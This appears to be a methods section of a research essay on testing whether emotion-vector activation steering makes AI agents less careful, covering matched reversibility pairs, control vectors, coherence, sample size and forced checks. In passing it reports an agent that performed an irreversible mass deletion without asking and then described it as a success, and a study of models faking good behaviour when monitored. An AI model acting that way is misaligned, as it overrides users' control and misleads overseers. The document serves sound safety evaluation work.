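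A good agent pauses before actions that it cannot undo and gets on with the rest. To measure this, researchers can give it pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the action is reversible, and compute

R = P(pause | irreversible) − P(pause | reversible)

An agent that asks permission for everything has an R of zero, and so does one that never asks. If steering lowers both rates equally, the agent interrupts its user less often but is as sensitive to danger as before. If only the first rate falls, the agent has become careless in the way that Anthropic's continuations of cut sessions suggest.

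*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 scenarios, including twelve pairs of this kind. In one pair, an agent cleaning up a downloads folder either moves a thumbnail to the trash or deletes it permanently. Ten models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to act immediately when the action was irreversible. It is hard to vary only one factor, however. Of the 24 pairs on reversibility and on the stakes of an action, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

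Measuring overall agreement with human judgments is a poor substitute for testing on matched pairs. A simple rule based on risky words agreed with the human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision differed between the two items in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs.

Steered models have to be tested on tasks they carry out with tools, because asking them what they would do isn't enough. All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The tasks also have to leave some doubt about what the user allowed. Three models that Pochampally gave explicit written rules followed them almost perfectly, so a careless agent and a careful one might score the same under such rules.

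The test should also cover the agent's report after it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent that carried out a mass deletion without asking, then presented it as a success and didn't mention that the deletion was irreversible.

### Which vectors to compare

An experiment that compares "happy" with no steering can't tell whether pleasantness, arousal or the push itself caused a change. The following set would separate them:

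| Vector | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Excited" | Pleasantness with high arousal |
| "Relaxed" | Pleasantness with low arousal |
| "Paranoid" | Unpleasantness with high arousal |
| "Gloomy" | Unpleasantness with low arousal |
| "Perfectionist" | Whether steering can increase checking in this setup |
| Calm scenes without people | Whether an implied safe setting is enough |
| Many random vectors | What any push of this size does |

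The "perfectionist" vector is a positive control. If it doesn't increase checking, the test may be unable to detect a change, and a null result for "relaxed" would be weak evidence of no effect. *PRISM* (2026) used a positive control in a study of whether models fake good behaviour when someone monitors them. Removing a direction known to control refusals raised compliance with harmful requests by 30.6 points in a Llama model but by only 3.4 in a Qwen model. The researchers therefore drew no causal conclusion from steering Qwen.

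The vector for calm scenes, such as empty beaches and quiet gardens, is a matched control that shares everything with the emotion vector except the emotion. If it made an agent as careless as the "relaxed" vector does, relaxation would explain little of the carelessness. *PRISM* used a similar control in the Llama model, comparing a supposed "faking" direction with one computed only from refusals, where the model could not have been faking compliance. The refusal-based direction raised compliance by 11.3 points per unit of strength and the "faking" direction by 7.4, so what the two had in common probably caused the effect.

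Random vectors are necessary as controls because they also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random vector reduced the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, the measured behaviour was 23.7 points higher with the vector under study than with the random one. A single random vector may be unusually harmless or harmful, so researchers need to test dozens to see the normal range.

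A vector of random numbers may also point in a direction that the model hardly uses. Elsewhere in its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic made control vectors from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Adding controls like these would clearly improve the experiment on destructive actions.

### Strength, coherence and length

Each vector needs to be tested at several strengths, because one that helps at low strength may do damage at high strength. Anthropic found that about 0.1 of the average activation length was the most it could use on Mythos Preview without producing odd text. Other models and vectors will have different limits. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steered a model between calm and stormy prose, tried eight strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Strong steering in the middle layers changed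 the prose most, but stronger steering also made the text less coherent.

Incoherent answers are usually wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) rated the coherence of steered answers from 1 to 5. Answers rated near 1 were right 30 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for those rated 5. Experimenters should set a minimum coherence in advance and discard any steering strength that falls below it, applying the same rule to every vector. Dropping only the incoherent answers instead would leave the steered model with an easier set of questions.

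Length is harder to control because steering may change it. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a 30-billion-parameter model along a direction for effort shortened its output by 28 percent and raised its accuracy from 81 to 88 percent. A positive-emotion vector that shortened answers might improve scores in the same way, without any effect specific to emotion.

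To test whether a steered model does better with the same amount of text, an experiment needs to give every condition the same series of length limits and force an answer at each one. But a relaxed model may write less because it checks less, and comparing only answers of equal length would then hide part of the loss in self-checking. The experiment therefore also needs a comparison in which each model stops on its own.

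### Items, trials and equivalence

Each model should answer the same test items under every steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which steering strongly changed behavior on some items, had no effect on others, and had the opposite of the intended effect on a few. Comparing results item by item also removes a lot of noise. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment on emotional prompts, differences between questions accounted for about half of the variation in results.

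The number of items depends on how often steering changes a result. Let q be the share of items that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong, and δ the true difference in accuracy. For an 80 percent chance of detecting δ at the usual 5 percent threshold, an experiment needs roughly

n ≈ 7.8 q / δ²

If steering changes the result on 10 percent of items, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 7,800 items, and detecting a difference of three takes about 870. Running the same 30 competition problems hundreds of times can't replace using more problems, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. *PRISM* accounted for repeated runs by resampling whole questions to compute its confidence intervals.

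An equivalence test is needed to show that a difference is too small to matter, because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance and concludes that two conditions are equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) used a margin of five percentage points for gains from reflection. That would be too wide here, since all the checking that Kang and colleagues measured added at most 3.5 points. *Sticks and Stones* was large enough to support a margin of half a point.

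Testing many vectors also creates false findings. Five vectors at four strengths on six measures make 120 comparisons, and about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Researchers should not test a strength on the items they used to choose it. Góral and colleagues set aside a quarter of MASK for tuning but included that quarter in their final scores.

### Forcing the check

Requiring every model to check before it commits, which sets c to 1 in the formula, would show whether steering reduces the willingness to check or the ability. With the invented figures for ordinary tasks, the unsteered model would then score 83.6 percent and the steered one 86.5 percent, so the best arrangement would be to steer the model and require a check. If steering had also halved the chance that a check repairs an error, the steered model would score only 80.5 percent, and requiring a check would not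 restore its lost ability. Happy people became careful again when they expected to justify their judgments, which gives some reason to hope that steering reduces only the willingness.

There are two simple ways to force a check. *Self-Correction Bench* added the word "Wait" after a model's error, which made models correct mistakes they had otherwise ignored. For agents, *SEAM* (2026) recreated the exact state of an agent about to confirm an action on a website. One copy continued as usual, while the other was first asked whether to submit or stop. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 points and lowered scores on harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

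The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, but changed almost nothing when the agent had read the crucial fact in an email several steps earlier. A forced check that fails may therefore have been too vague, and a better one would tell the agent to reread its instructions as well as the command. The unsteered agent should get the same question, because otherwise an improvement that any agent would show could be mistaken for a reversal of steering's effect.

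Researchers should also turn the steering on and off separately for drafting and checking. If an unsteered model corrects a steered model's drafts more often than the steered model does, steering has weakened the check. If both correct equally few drafts, steering has produced mistakes that are harder to find or fix.

### Results that would confirm or refute the trade-off

To confirm the trade-off, a study would have to show that the same pleasant vector, at the same strength, both raises capability and weakens self-checking on new items, and that both effects are larger than those of random vectors of equal size. Fewer rechecks alone shouldn't count as weaker self-checking. An outcome that matters to users has to get worse, such as the share of errors repaired, the Brier score, honesty under pressure, or R.

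| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Capability rises and checking gets worse at the same strength | There is a trade-off |
| Capability rises, and checking is equivalent on every measure | The gain has no measured cost |
| Checking gets worse, and capability is equivalent or lower | Steering only does harm |
| Random vectors have the same effects | Disturbance is the likely cause |
| "Relaxed" weakens checking, but "excited" and "gloomy" do not | The combination of pleasantness and low arousal matters |
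| "Relaxed" and "gloomy" weaken checking, but "excited" does not | Low arousal matters more than pleasantness |
| The gain disappears once every answer is readable and equally long | The model did not become more capable |

If a confidence interval includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter, the experiment hasn't settled the question.

If steering improves drafts at strengths too low to harm checking, engineers could choose one of those strengths and get better drafts without harming checking. For example, "excited" might improve drafts at a strength of 0.02 and do no harm to checking below 0.08. Plotting the share of errors repaired against draft accuracy, with one point for each strength, would show whether such a range exists.
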